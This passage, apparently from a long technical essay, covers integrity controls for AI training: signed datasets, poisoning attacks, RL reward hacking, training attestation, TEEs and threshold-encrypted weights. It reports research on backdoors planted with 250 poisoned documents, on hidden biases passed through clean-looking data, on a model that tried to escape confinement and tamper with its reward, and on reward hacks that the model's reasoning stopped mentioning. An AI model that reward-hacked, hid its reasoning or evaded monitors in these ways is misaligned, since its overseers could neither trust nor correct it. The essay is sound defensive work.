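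This would stop someone who edits the label file after the signing, but not a dishonest labelling company, which Dahme also counts as a possible attacker, because the company can enter the wrong labels before anyone signs. Reporting test results for each class separately works better in that case and takes less work. A table showing that the model now recognises 4% of trucks would alarm anyone who read it. The table is reliable only if the test labels are right, so the ministry should have different people label the test images and sign them as a separate dataset.

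### Data that was bad before anyone signed

A signed dataset has not changed since the approvers signed it, but it may already have contained bad data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks, only one of which hashes prevent.

Many large image datasets are lists of web links with captions, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. Anyone who downloads such a dataset gets whatever is at those addresses that day. Carlini and colleagues studied ten of these datasets and found that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domain names to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them. They found no sign that anyone had done so. If the maintainers publish a hash of each original picture, downloaders can reject replacements, and six of the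 ten datasets now have such hashes.

However, the check also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images listed in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others. A program that downloads images from the web therefore has to discard files that don't match and continue, or it would never finish. If the ministry uses web images, it should do this once, keep and sign its own copy, and from then on stop loading at any mismatch. Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

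In the other attack, someone edits a Wikipedia article shortly before Wikipedia makes one of its regular copies of the encyclopedia. An editor may undo the change within minutes, but the copy keeps it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English articles in a copy this way. The copy's hash would be correct, so everyone who downloaded it would successfully verify the vandalised articles. They propose holding each copy back and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it. The ministry could likewise hold new images for a week before anyone can sign them, which gives analysts time to notice mistakes.

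### 250 documents

An attacker needs little bad data to plant a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They hid 100, 250 or 500 bad documents in the training data, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor, meaning that they wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

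For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A person who read a million tokens (words or parts of words) of that text, chosen at random, would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing one. Sampling is close to useless at this scale, though it works for the ministry's 6,200 new images.

The result also weakens official guidance from the NSA, which suggested five months earlier that adding clean data could outnumber a few poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. The largest models in the experiment saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and were no harder to poison. Further training on clean data did gradually weaken a different backdoor, so cleaning up afterwards may help more than diluting the data beforehand. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the attack's goal because it is easy to measure. That goal is crude, but they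 found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

Image datasets also appear to be vulnerable. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in a dataset of about 400 million, a model trained on it misclassified the picture they had targeted 60% of the time.

This matters to the ministry because it starts from a general image-recognition model that somebody else trained, quite possibly on pictures from the web. The ministry's signatures cover its own archive and fix the exact starting weights, but they don't cover the data used to train those weights. NSA advises buyers to ask the developers of such models to certify that the training data contained nothing they knew to be compromised. This certification is useful, but it wouldn't cover 250 poisoned documents that the developer never noticed.

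### Bad data that looks clean

A careful reader who found one of those documents would see that something was wrong, but might find nothing wrong with the data used in subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers told a language model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained another model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, that model sometimes chose cats.

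Ordinary sentences can have the same effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models acquired a preference for dolphins or eagles from accurate paraphrases of unrelated text. The preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points, and by almost as much when the text contradicted that preference.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, using a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions the model received before each question. In one test, the model named wolves 50% of the time when these instructions were the same as in training, and 13% of the time when there were none.

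In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a more robust version that passed a hidden liking for a country or a political figure between models from different companies. It survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including a filtering model given an exact description of the attack. In most of the tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, which favours the attacker. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, so adding clean examples should weaken this attack, unlike the one with 250 documents.

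All of these experiments used language models, and it isn't clear that a vehicle classifier would pick up anything similar. The results matter to the ministry if it uses another model to label its pictures or generate artificial ones. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that produced it, may still work when filtering fails. Both would take the ministry little effort. Each image's record can include the hash of any model that labelled or generated it, and the approvers can insist on seeing test results for that model before they sign.

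### Reinforcement learning

A quorum can sign a dataset only if the dataset exists before the job starts, but in reinforcement learning the training data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks during the run. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model tries in hour 20 depends on what it learned in hour 19, so nobody can hash the attempts in advance.

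Suppose the ministry also wants a model that plans routes for its drones, and trains it in a simulator. The approvers can sign the environment (the simulator and its maps), the reward code that scores each flight, and the generator, a program that creates new missions. If another model does the scoring, the manifest also needs a hash of that model's weights. The environment should not connect to outside services, because their answers might change during the run.

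These programs are short compared with a million images, but they are harder to judge. For example, the reward code might give one point for every launcher the drone reports. That looks sensible, and two competent reviewers might well approve it. The model may then learn to circle a single launcher and report it ten times for ten points. Engineers call this reward hacking. Every hash and signature remains valid because the fault is in the approved code.

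The approvers therefore need evidence of how the environment behaves, as well as its code. An engineer could train a small model in it for an hour and show them the highest-scoring flights, where reward hacking is most likely to appear. During the real run, software can record and hash each attempt. These records let the ministry spot trouble early, stop the job and go back to an earlier checkpoint, though they can't prevent bad training data.

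### Anthropic's April 2026 freeze

AI laboratories train their models in many such environments, and checking them all is difficult. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. In February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

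In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and the software that runs the environments, and introduced an agreed specification that every environment and reward must meet. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks, faulty configuration and similar problems. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and certified again before it could enter another training run.

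A later experiment suggests that such faults can affect a model's behavior well beyond the training task. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its confined environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The concentration of faulty environments was extreme, so the experiment doesn't show what one among hundreds would do.

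Anthropic doesn't say how many people must certify an environment, or whether software blocks uncertified ones. The ministry could enforce a similar rule by having its approvers sign the hash of each certified environment. The scheduler would then reject any environment edited after signing, and the approvers could impose a freeze by declining to sign new versions.

Signatures would not have fixed the other problem Anthropic reported. Its automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The ministry should go further and require a second person to agree to each dismissal, preferably someone who didn't build the environment. This will take up a good deal of reviewers' time if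 more than one environment in ten gets flagged, but without it a single reviewer can let a faulty environment into training by dismissing a warning.

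## Proving that the approved inputs produced the weights

Suppose the ministry's December retraining follows every rule. Two engineers reviewed the code, three approvers signed the manifest, and the scheduler checked it all before starting the job. Thirty hours later, a file of weights appears in the folder candidates/2026-0117. The approvers couldn't have signed this file's hash in advance, because nobody knows the hash until training ends. The file also doesn't identify the code or images used to produce it. A cluster administrator could have trained on other images or copied a different file into the folder.

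Examining the weights after training doesn't settle whether the approved inputs produced them. Membership inference tests estimate whether a model trained on a particular example, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) points out that they can neither reliably confirm it nor rule it out. The ministry therefore needs evidence from the run itself. It can have the training platform sign a record, train on hardware that shields the job from the platform's operator, run the job again elsewhere, or require a mathematical proof. These options get stronger and more expensive roughly in that order, but a dishonest operator can still fake something under each of them.

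### A record signed by the training platform

The option with the least overhead works like the provenance that a build server signs for a program. When the job ends, the platform hashes the weights, lists the inputs it used and signs the list. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* sets out six kinds of claim for such a record, and the ministry's approval manifest already specifies most of them.

| Claim | What it covers | Fixed by the manifest? |
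|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset versions and hashes, and how the job samples from them | Yes |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and commits | Yes |
| Software environment | Container hash and library versions | Yes |
| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds | Yes, through the settings file |
| Hardware | Type of chip, driver versions | No |
| The run | Start and end times, hashes of the log and the weights | No |

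The last row links the weights to everything above it. Before a release, software can compare the record with the signed manifest and reject any weights whose record lists a different dataset or container. Because the record contains the weights' own hash, nobody can attach one model's valid record to another model.

The paper also lists six release claims, which help the recipient handle the file safely. They cover the file's name and hash, its format, any code inside it, the results of malware scans and of basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. The format matters because some common weight formats, including Python's pickle, can run code hidden in the file when someone loads it.

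A gate checks these claims before a file enters training, fine-tuning or deployment, and allows, blocks or quarantines the file. In the paper's example, a team wants to fine-tune an unsigned model from a public site, and the model's file format can run code. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and logs what is missing, so the team knows to convert it to a safer format or find a signed copy. If the organisation has an isolated machine for opening suspicious files, it can load the model there, and the gate blocks the file if the model tries to contact an outside server. The ministry could use the same gate to check the general image-recognition model it bought.

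Quarantine is sensible because many suppliers still don't sign anything. But *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a proposal with a test plan and no measurements yet. The key thing to measure is how many harmless files the gate would quarantine, since people who release twenty harmless files a week will probably release a harmful one too. Checks of this kind also can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, as the paper notes.

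A dishonest operator can fake the whole record because it controls the software that writes it. The platform could train on poisoned images and sign a record listing the approved dataset. Keeping the signing key in an HSM prevents the operator from copying it, but the HSM will sign whatever list the platform sends. The ministry should still require these records, because they cost almost nothing and catch tampering and mistakes by people who don't run the platform, such as an engineer who swaps the weights file or uses last year's images by mistake.

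### Records from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that shields a program from the machine's operator and can attest to which program is running. If the training job runs inside one, the operator can no longer change the record by editing a script.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype of this built on Intel TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Before training starts, a program called the attestation client hashes every input and compares the hashes with a list of expected values. It also uses the processor's attestation to check that the right software is running. During training, it tracks changes to the weights and settings. When training ends, it hashes the weights and signs a record of the run with a key generated inside the TEE.

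The record then goes into a log whose existing entries can't be changed. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain. An investigator could trace the December weights back to the ministry's dataset and the purchased model, and further if the model's supplier had kept the same kind of records.

The chain shows what ran, but not whether anyone approved it. Whoever sets the expected values could approve a job alone, so the ministry should have the client read those values from a manifest with three valid signatures.

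In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, which would add less than 2.4 hours to the ministry's 30-hour job. Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two models, a version of the language model BERT and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Producing the records accounted for most of the delay. The researchers also found that reusing earlier results cut the time needed to check records by up to half. They cite an earlier study that ran Llama 2, a much larger language model, in TEEs with less than 10% overhead.

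These results are encouraging, but they leave out much of what makes modern training hard to protect. Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processors or other accelerators. Atlas's TEE covers the main processor and protects data moving between it and the accelerators, but Spoczynski and colleagues describe attesting the accelerators themselves as a remaining obstacle. Without that attestation, the record shows which images the protected program sent to the graphics processor but gives much weaker evidence of what the processor did with them.

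Training across many machines is harder still, and Atlas leaves it to future work. Each machine would need its own TEE and would have to check the others' attestations. The system would also have to protect the updates that the machines constantly exchange, or an operator could change the weights by altering those updates in transit. A large laboratory can't avoid this problem, but the ministry may be able to, because its manifest allows as few as eight accelerators, which can fit in a single server.

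The operator of a TEE-backed platform still has physical possession of the machines. Atlas does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing, although researchers have used both against TEEs. Atlas also assumes that the log is trustworthy and the people who check it are honest, so the ministry shouldn't let the platform's operator run the log.

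As with an approved template, an operator who controls the random seed could also cheat while keeping an accurate record, by running the job many times and handing over the worst model. To prevent this, the manifest should fix the seed, and the release check should search the log for other runs under the same serial number. The check works only if every run must write to the log before it can save any weights.

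### Running the job again

The ministry could instead give the signed manifest to a second team with its own cluster, have it repeat the job, and compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. If the hashes match, any tampering with the first run must have been repeated exactly in the second. This method doesn't require a special processor or trust in the first operator.

Proof is difficult because two runs with the same approved inputs usually produce different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

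Real chips usually keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions in each training step. A graphics processor divides the work among thousands of small units, and some programs add up the results in whatever order the units finish. Clusters have the same problem when they combine results from several machines. After the first step, one weight might differ by a millionth between two runs. That slightly changes the model's errors in the next step, and the gap can grow. After 30 hours, the two models may have similar test scores but quite different weights. Their hashes would differ even if the models differed in only one digit of one weight.

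Engineers can make a run repeatable by controlling everything that affects the order of its calculations. They fix the random seeds and the order of the images, and choose versions of each operation that always add in the same sequence. They also turn off autotuning, which tries several methods at the start of a job and keeps the fastest, because it may choose a different method next time. The second cluster needs the same type of chip, library versions and number of processors. The ministry's manifest allows 8 to 16 processors, so the second team would have to use the number the scheduler recorded for the original run. A job that restarts after a crash must also restore its random number generator to the state it had when the job saved the checkpoint.

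Repeatable training takes from a few per cent longer to several times as long as normal training, depending on the model and the chips. Some operations have fast repeatable versions, but others have only slow ones or none, and engineers then have to rewrite that part of the program.

Suppose it makes the ministry's job 50% slower. Each run would take 45 hours, so running it twice would take 90 hours of computing instead of 30. The ministry retrains once every three weeks, or 504 hours, so it has time for that. A laboratory that trains one model for months on tens of thousands of chips can't realistically repeat the run.

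Rerunning only part of the job takes less compute than rerunning all of it. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and logs the data used between them. A checker picks some segments, reruns each one from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding differences have little time to grow over a short segment, so the checker can accept close results instead of requiring identical ones.

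Suppose the ministry divides its 30-hour job into 60 segments of half an hour and reruns 6 of them at random. If an operator tampered with 10 of the 60, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is

1 − (50·49·48·47·46·45)/(60·59·58·57·56·55) ≈ 0.68

If the operator tampered with only one segment, the chance falls to 6/60, or 10%. Raising it to 95% would mean rerunning 57 segments, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole job.

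Spot checks therefore work best against tampering that lasts. Akgül and colleagues simulated 200 participants training a model together and checked 10% of their steps in each round. The checks detected altered learning rates and forbidden training examples more than 99% of the time within two rounds. A saboteur who wants the model to mistake one kind of launcher for a truck may need much less time than two rounds. The last half hour of training would be an attractive time to insert such a backdoor, because further training on clean data can gradually remove it. The ministry should always rerun the final segments, along with a random selection of the others.

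The checker must also choose the segments after the operator has handed over the hashes of all the checkpoints, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could train honestly for those segments alone. Akgül and colleagues criticise proof-of-learning because it often relies on logs that a dishonest trainer can select or manipulate. A checker that accepts close results also lets the operator make small harmful changes in every segment, each within the allowed difference.

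Requiring identical weights closes that opening, which is a good reason for the ministry to pay for repeatable training. It doesn't protect against weaknesses the two clusters share. If both use the same compromised image decoder, they will produce the same bad weights, and the hashes will match. If both have the same administrator, that person can skip the second run and copy the first result.

### Proofs that need no trusted machine

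A cryptographic proof could in principle remove the need to trust any operator. The trainer produces a short file showing that a particular calculation on particular inputs produced the output, and anyone can check the file without repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the inputs secret, so a contractor could prove that it had trained on the ministry's dataset without showing the images to an inspector.

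Akgül and colleagues designed such a system for fine-tuning language models. The trainer first publishes hashes of the starting weights and the training rules, along with the root of a Merkle tree over the dataset. For each step of training, the trainer's software proves that the examples belong to that tree and that it calculated the corrections properly and applied them under the published rules. Each proof includes the model's hash before and after the step, so if a step is missing, the hashes on either side of the gap won't match. The software then combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

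The final proof is about 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in about 181 milliseconds. On a server with up to four graphics processors, proving each training step took 16.8 seconds with a small trainable add-on and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. If the server proved one step at a time, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours with the smaller add-on and 87 with the larger. Combining 10,000 proofs took less than nine minutes more. Doubling the length of the training texts from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised the time per step from 16.8 to 40 seconds.

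Those times cover only LoRA add-ons. By Akgül and colleagues' comparison with earlier systems, proving an update to all the weights involves roughly ten times as many equations, and they don't claim to have made such proofs practical. The proof system also works with whole numbers, so the software has to approximate the usual arithmetic. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

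The timings warrant caution. Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its size, so nobody can scale the results to another model. They also put each step at a few million equations, but a batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each contains about 131,000 tokens, and even a small language model calculates hundreds of numbers per token in every layer. That is tens of millions of numbers per layer. It's hard to see how a few million equations could check them all, so the proof may cover only part of the calculation. Someone would need to reproduce the result on a named model before a defence ministry relied on it.

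If the proof does cover the whole calculation, an operator can't fake the arithmetic. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate and another setting in the middle of a run, the proofs failed immediately. The operator may still be able to influence which examples are used. In one version of the system, a secret random seed determines which examples go into each step, and the proof shows only that they came from the approved dataset and stayed within the limits on each category. A dishonest operator could privately try hundreds of seeds and keep the one that produces the worst model. The other version publishes the seed so a checker can reproduce the selection. The ministry would need that version, with the seed fixed in its signed settings.

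For the vehicle model, a second run on a separate cluster is a better choice than a proof. It covers all the weights, works with the ministry's existing training code and takes a predictable amount of time. Proofs will make more sense when the trainer can't share the data, or when many outsiders need to check the same model and none of them can afford to train it again.

### Accurate records of mistaken training

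All four methods compare what happened with what the approvers signed. If the signed code or settings contain a mistake, the two still match, even though the model learns the wrong thing.

Before Anthropic's April freeze, for example, some runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, where messy code had built up over time.

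Those runs went wrong by mistake, without any attack. A training record for one of them could still have listed the right commit, settings file and hardware, and a second run from the same inputs would have repeated the mistake. A cryptographic proof would have shown with near certainty that the run followed its configuration, which had the model train on its own reasoning.

Google has tried to measure how training on written reasoning affects a model. It analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

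Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Someone tracking only the terms would have thought the model was cheating less. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

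In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. A single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but it illustrates why accidental training on reasoning matters to an approver who relies on a summary of it. The summary can look better while the behaviour gets worse.

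Approvers can catch some of these errors if the record covers both which inputs the training program received and what it did with them. For a language model, the program could record which parts of the text each reward or penalty affected, and stop if any reward or penalty affected the reasoning. Anthropic has added technical safeguards to reduce the risk of accidentally training on reasoning.

The ministry's vehicle model produces no written reasoning, but its settings can cause similar problems. Suppose the signed dataset contains 9,000 pictures of launchers, and a setting that discards small images removes 6,900 of them. Every hash in the training record would still be correct. But if the training program also counted the images of each type that reached the model, the approvers would see 2,100 launchers instead of the expected 9,000. They could run the same count in a ten-minute trial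 before signing the full job. The counting program should run inside the TEE, if the ministry has one, so that the operator can't edit the totals.

People also have to look at how the model behaves. Anthropic decided to discard three days of training on Mythos Preview partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. An input hash could not have revealed that. Once someone notices such a problem, though, good records make it much easier to fix. Engineers can search for every run that used the faulty settings, find the models that descend from those runs, and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

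## Weights that only a quorum can decrypt

A training record shows where the ministry's December weights came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file or loading it on an unapproved machine. Encryption can make a copy unusable without the key. If recovering the key takes three of the five approvers, an administrator who controls the storage system can't decrypt the weights alone.

To train or run the model, however, some machine has to hold the decrypted weights in its memory, and from then on their safety depends on that machine.

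### Wrapping a 32-byte key

With threshold encryption, *k* of the *n* holders of key shares must cooperate to decrypt the data. It is far too slow for a large file, so the ministry would encrypt the weights with a small key and use threshold encryption only on that key.

When training ends, the training program generates a random 32-byte key and uses it to encrypt the weights with AES-GCM, a fast standard method in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. AES-GCM also adds a tag to the data, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The program then encrypts the key with the approvers' group public key, a step called wrapping, and stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights. Finally, it erases the original key.

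The example from the section on cryptography can show how the approvers unwrap it. The group's private key there was 11, and the approvers' shares were 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. (A real ministry should use separate keys for signing and encryption.) The arithmetic here uses powers of 8 and keeps only the remainder after division by 103. These powers repeat every 17 steps, so they work with shares calculated modulo 17.

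The group's public key is 8¹¹, which leaves 23. To wrap the small key, the training program picks a random number, here 6, and computes two values:

- 8⁶ leaves 9, which the program stores openly
- 23⁶ leaves 66, which the program uses to scramble the 32-byte key and then erases

Anyone who wants the key back needs the number 66. Each approver's device raises 9 to the power of its own share and sends out the result, called a partial decryption. Approvers 1, 2 and 3 get 81, 8 and 13. Their weights are 3, −3 and 1, as before, and this time the weights go in the exponents:

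81³ · 8⁻³ · 13 = 66 (mod 103)

where 8⁻³ means dividing by 8 three times in remainder arithmetic. The shares stay on the approvers' devices, and no device ever computes the private key. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards from a partial decryption to the share behind it.

Wrapping a key requires only the public key, so anyone can do it without the approvers. With threshold encryption, one set of shares can decrypt any number of files. If the ministry instead split each 32-byte key into Shamir shares, it would have to deliver five new shares for every file it encrypts.

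However, a large quantum computer could break this kind of wrapping. The problem is more urgent for encryption than for signatures, because the ministry can replace a signature method before such a computer exists but can't recall an encrypted file that somebody has already stolen. It could wrap the key a second time with a quantum-resistant method, so that a thief would have to break both.

### Releasing the key to an approved program

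The approvers should send their partial decryptions only to a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), after checking which program it is, because the administrator of an ordinary server could combine them and keep the key. This method, called attested key release, has four steps.

1. The program starts inside the TEE and creates a temporary key pair. The private half never leaves the TEE.
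2. The processor signs an attestation containing the program's hash, the temporary public key and a random number that the approvers have just supplied. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation.
3. Each approver's device compares the program's hash with the one in the signed manifest. If they match, the device encrypts its partial decryption with the temporary public key and sends it.
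4. The program combines three partial decryptions, recovers the 32-byte key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The network and the server's operator see only encrypted data, and no single approver ever holds the key to the weights. Three dishonest approvers could still form a quorum and decrypt the weights elsewhere by combining their partial decryptions.

Attestation checks need not slow a running model. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that attests the CPU and GPU before serving a language model. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the system added no overhead beyond the TEE's own.

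### Two terabytes and 32 bytes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that one processor core can run AES-GCM at up to 13.9 gigabytes a second. Decrypting the whole model on one core would therefore take

2,000 / 13.9 ≈ 144 seconds

or about 2.4 minutes, and several cores can share the work. AES-GCM can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the software splits the file into numbered chunks.

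The approvers handle only the wrapped key, so their part takes the same time whether the model is the ministry's vehicle model, at say 200 megabytes, or the trillion-parameter model. Applying threshold encryption directly to 2 terabytes of weights would require processing 62.5 billion blocks of 32 bytes. At 10,000 blocks a second, each approver's device would need about 72 days.

Changing the approvers also takes little work if the ministry only needs to wrap the same key for a new group. If it suspects somebody has learned the 32-byte key, it has to encrypt the weights again under a new one. That takes minutes, but the old key still decrypts every old copy.

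### Copies made after decryption

The quorum decides whether a program gets the weights, but doesn't control what the program does with them. An approved program might save an unencrypted copy for debugging, or write part of its memory to disk when it crashes. Engineers may also convert the weights to a smaller format for the drones. This creates a second file that needs its own protection, because anyone who can read it doesn't need to decrypt the original.

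The approvers therefore need to know every way a program can write data out before they approve it. The simplest rule is that the program may write weights only in encrypted form, wrapped for the same five approvers. The ministry's manifest also helps by blocking outside network access.

Without a TEE, the server's operator can bypass this process and read the weights from memory. A cloud company's administrators can normally inspect the virtual machines that customers rent, because the company's software controls them. Intel's TDX, the TEE in the Atlas prototype, encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. NVIDIA's equivalent extends this protection to graphics processors. On Blackwell chips, it also encrypts the links between processors, according to Asad and Grunseid.

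### Checkpoints and restarts at night

Suppose the ministry's 30-hour job saves a checkpoint every half hour. The program can generate a new key for each of the 60 checkpoints and wrap it with the group's public key, so nobody needs to approve a save. Checkpoints from large training runs also contain data needed to resume training, and can be several times the size of the weights. Sixteen cores at the speed above could still encrypt 10 terabytes in about 45 seconds.

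Reading a checkpoint back is harder, because each restart needs three partial decryptions, at whatever hour it happens. The approvers could keep them ready on a server, but whoever controls that server could then use them.

The sample manifest allows three restarts without new signatures, and encryption can work the same way. The program would wrap each checkpoint key twice, once for the five approvers and once for an automatic key service. The service would release a key only to the same attested program, under the same serial number, and only for the latest checkpoint. The service would need a counter that the operator can't reset, perhaps inside a hardware security module (HSM). Otherwise, someone could restore an old copy of the service and get three more restarts. When the job ends, the service would delete its private key. An attacker who took over the service before then could read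 that job's checkpoints but no other weights.

Organisations that serve a model to many users have a larger version of this problem. If 500 servers each restart once a month, about 17 restart every day, and a three-person rule would require 50 approvals daily. The approvers would do better to approve a policy that lists the program, the weights, the permitted machines and an expiry date. The key service can then apply the policy without them, including at night. This gives up some protection, because an attacker who can fool the service no longer needs to fool three people. Any change to the policy should therefore need a quorum.

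### The cost of a TEE

Asad and Grunseid measured how much a TEE slows down a server with eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their method is sound. They ran each task on the same machine with the protection on and off. Language models produced about 1% to 3% less output per second with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% less with standard software.

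The gap comes mostly from how the software sends commands. Each command to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one test, generating a token took 181 commands, and sending them one at a time made the protected version 2.4 times slower. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it as a single command, the difference fell to 4%.

Training on all eight processors took 10% to 13% longer, because the processors constantly exchange encrypted data. That would add three to four hours to the ministry's job. Engineers also lose detailed performance tracing, which NVIDIA disables in this mode to keep protected data from leaking through it.

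The trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit on this server at two bytes per parameter, because the processors have 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, or 183 gigabytes each. The model would need a second server or a more compact format. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers or test whether the protection resists attack.

Researchers have broken TEE attestation on recent processors by physically tampering with the hardware. Intel and AMD respond that their products do not protect against such attacks. A forged attestation is a serious problem for attested key release, because every approver's device would accept it and send its partial decryption to the attacker. The ministry can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from processors it owns and keeping them in a guarded room. A customer who rents machines in someone else's building has to trust the owner to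 keep them physically secure.

### Computing on shared weights

Another method never puts the readable weights on any one machine. Suppose one weight is 11. Server A holds 4 and server B holds 7. To multiply the weight by a pixel value of 3, A computes 12 and B computes 21, and the results add up to 33. Neither server has seen the number 11. (Real systems use remainders, so that a share on its own reveals nothing.)

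The work gets much slower when the pixel is secret too. If A holds 1 and B holds 2, the full product is

(4 + 7)(1 + 2) = 4·1 + 4·2 + 7·1 + 7·2

and the two middle terms each need a number from both servers. The servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute them without revealing anything. Neural networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, such as comparing two numbers, and these take still more messages.

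Approvers can keep control after the model starts if each runs a server and the model needs all the servers. Any approver can then stop the model by withdrawing their server, whereas approvers who release a decryption key can't take it back.

This is too slow for almost everything the ministry does. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, reports that the PUMA system took about five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes more than eight hours. PUMA splits the work among three parties and assumes that they all follow the protocol, though they may try to learn secrets from the messages they see.

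Newer systems are faster, but researchers mostly test them on small models. On BERT-large, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the delay by about a quarter compared with an earlier system, Sigma. Adding approvers increases the delay. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for small models from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

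| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| TEE on B200, running language models, well configured | About 1% to 3% (Asad and Grunseid) |
| TEE on B200, running language models, standard software | 30% to 40% (Asad and Grunseid) |
| TEE on eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% (Asad and Grunseid) |
| Shared weights, 7-billion-parameter model, three parties | About 5 minutes per token (*From Models to Services*) |

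TEEs give similar results on older chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that running in a TEE reduced the throughput of NVIDIA's H100 by 4% to 8%, and by less with larger workloads. A TEE is the only practical choice for the ministry's training. Computing on weights that stay split into shares might suit an occasional test of one allied force's model on another's secret images, when neither will hand over what it holds.

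### Anthropic's two-party control

AI laboratories have published more about who may access their weights than about splitting the decryption keys. Anthropic's July 2023 statement *Frontier model security* called for two-party control of advanced AI systems. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had automated such a rule for its weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

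This is software-enforced dual control, so a thief with one stolen account probably can't get the weights. Unlike threshold encryption, it is an access rule. Software checks that a second person agreed and then grants permission. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the second person holds part of a key, so whoever controls the permission software could grant access alone, unless other safeguards prevent it. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, so some presumably existed.

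With an access rule, servers can restart without anyone's approval, and the company can't lose its weights because someone lost a key share, as a trustee did in the IACR election. Those are good reasons for a company that serves a model to millions of people to prefer an access rule for everyday use. Threshold encryption would make more sense for backups and for models the company has decided not to use.

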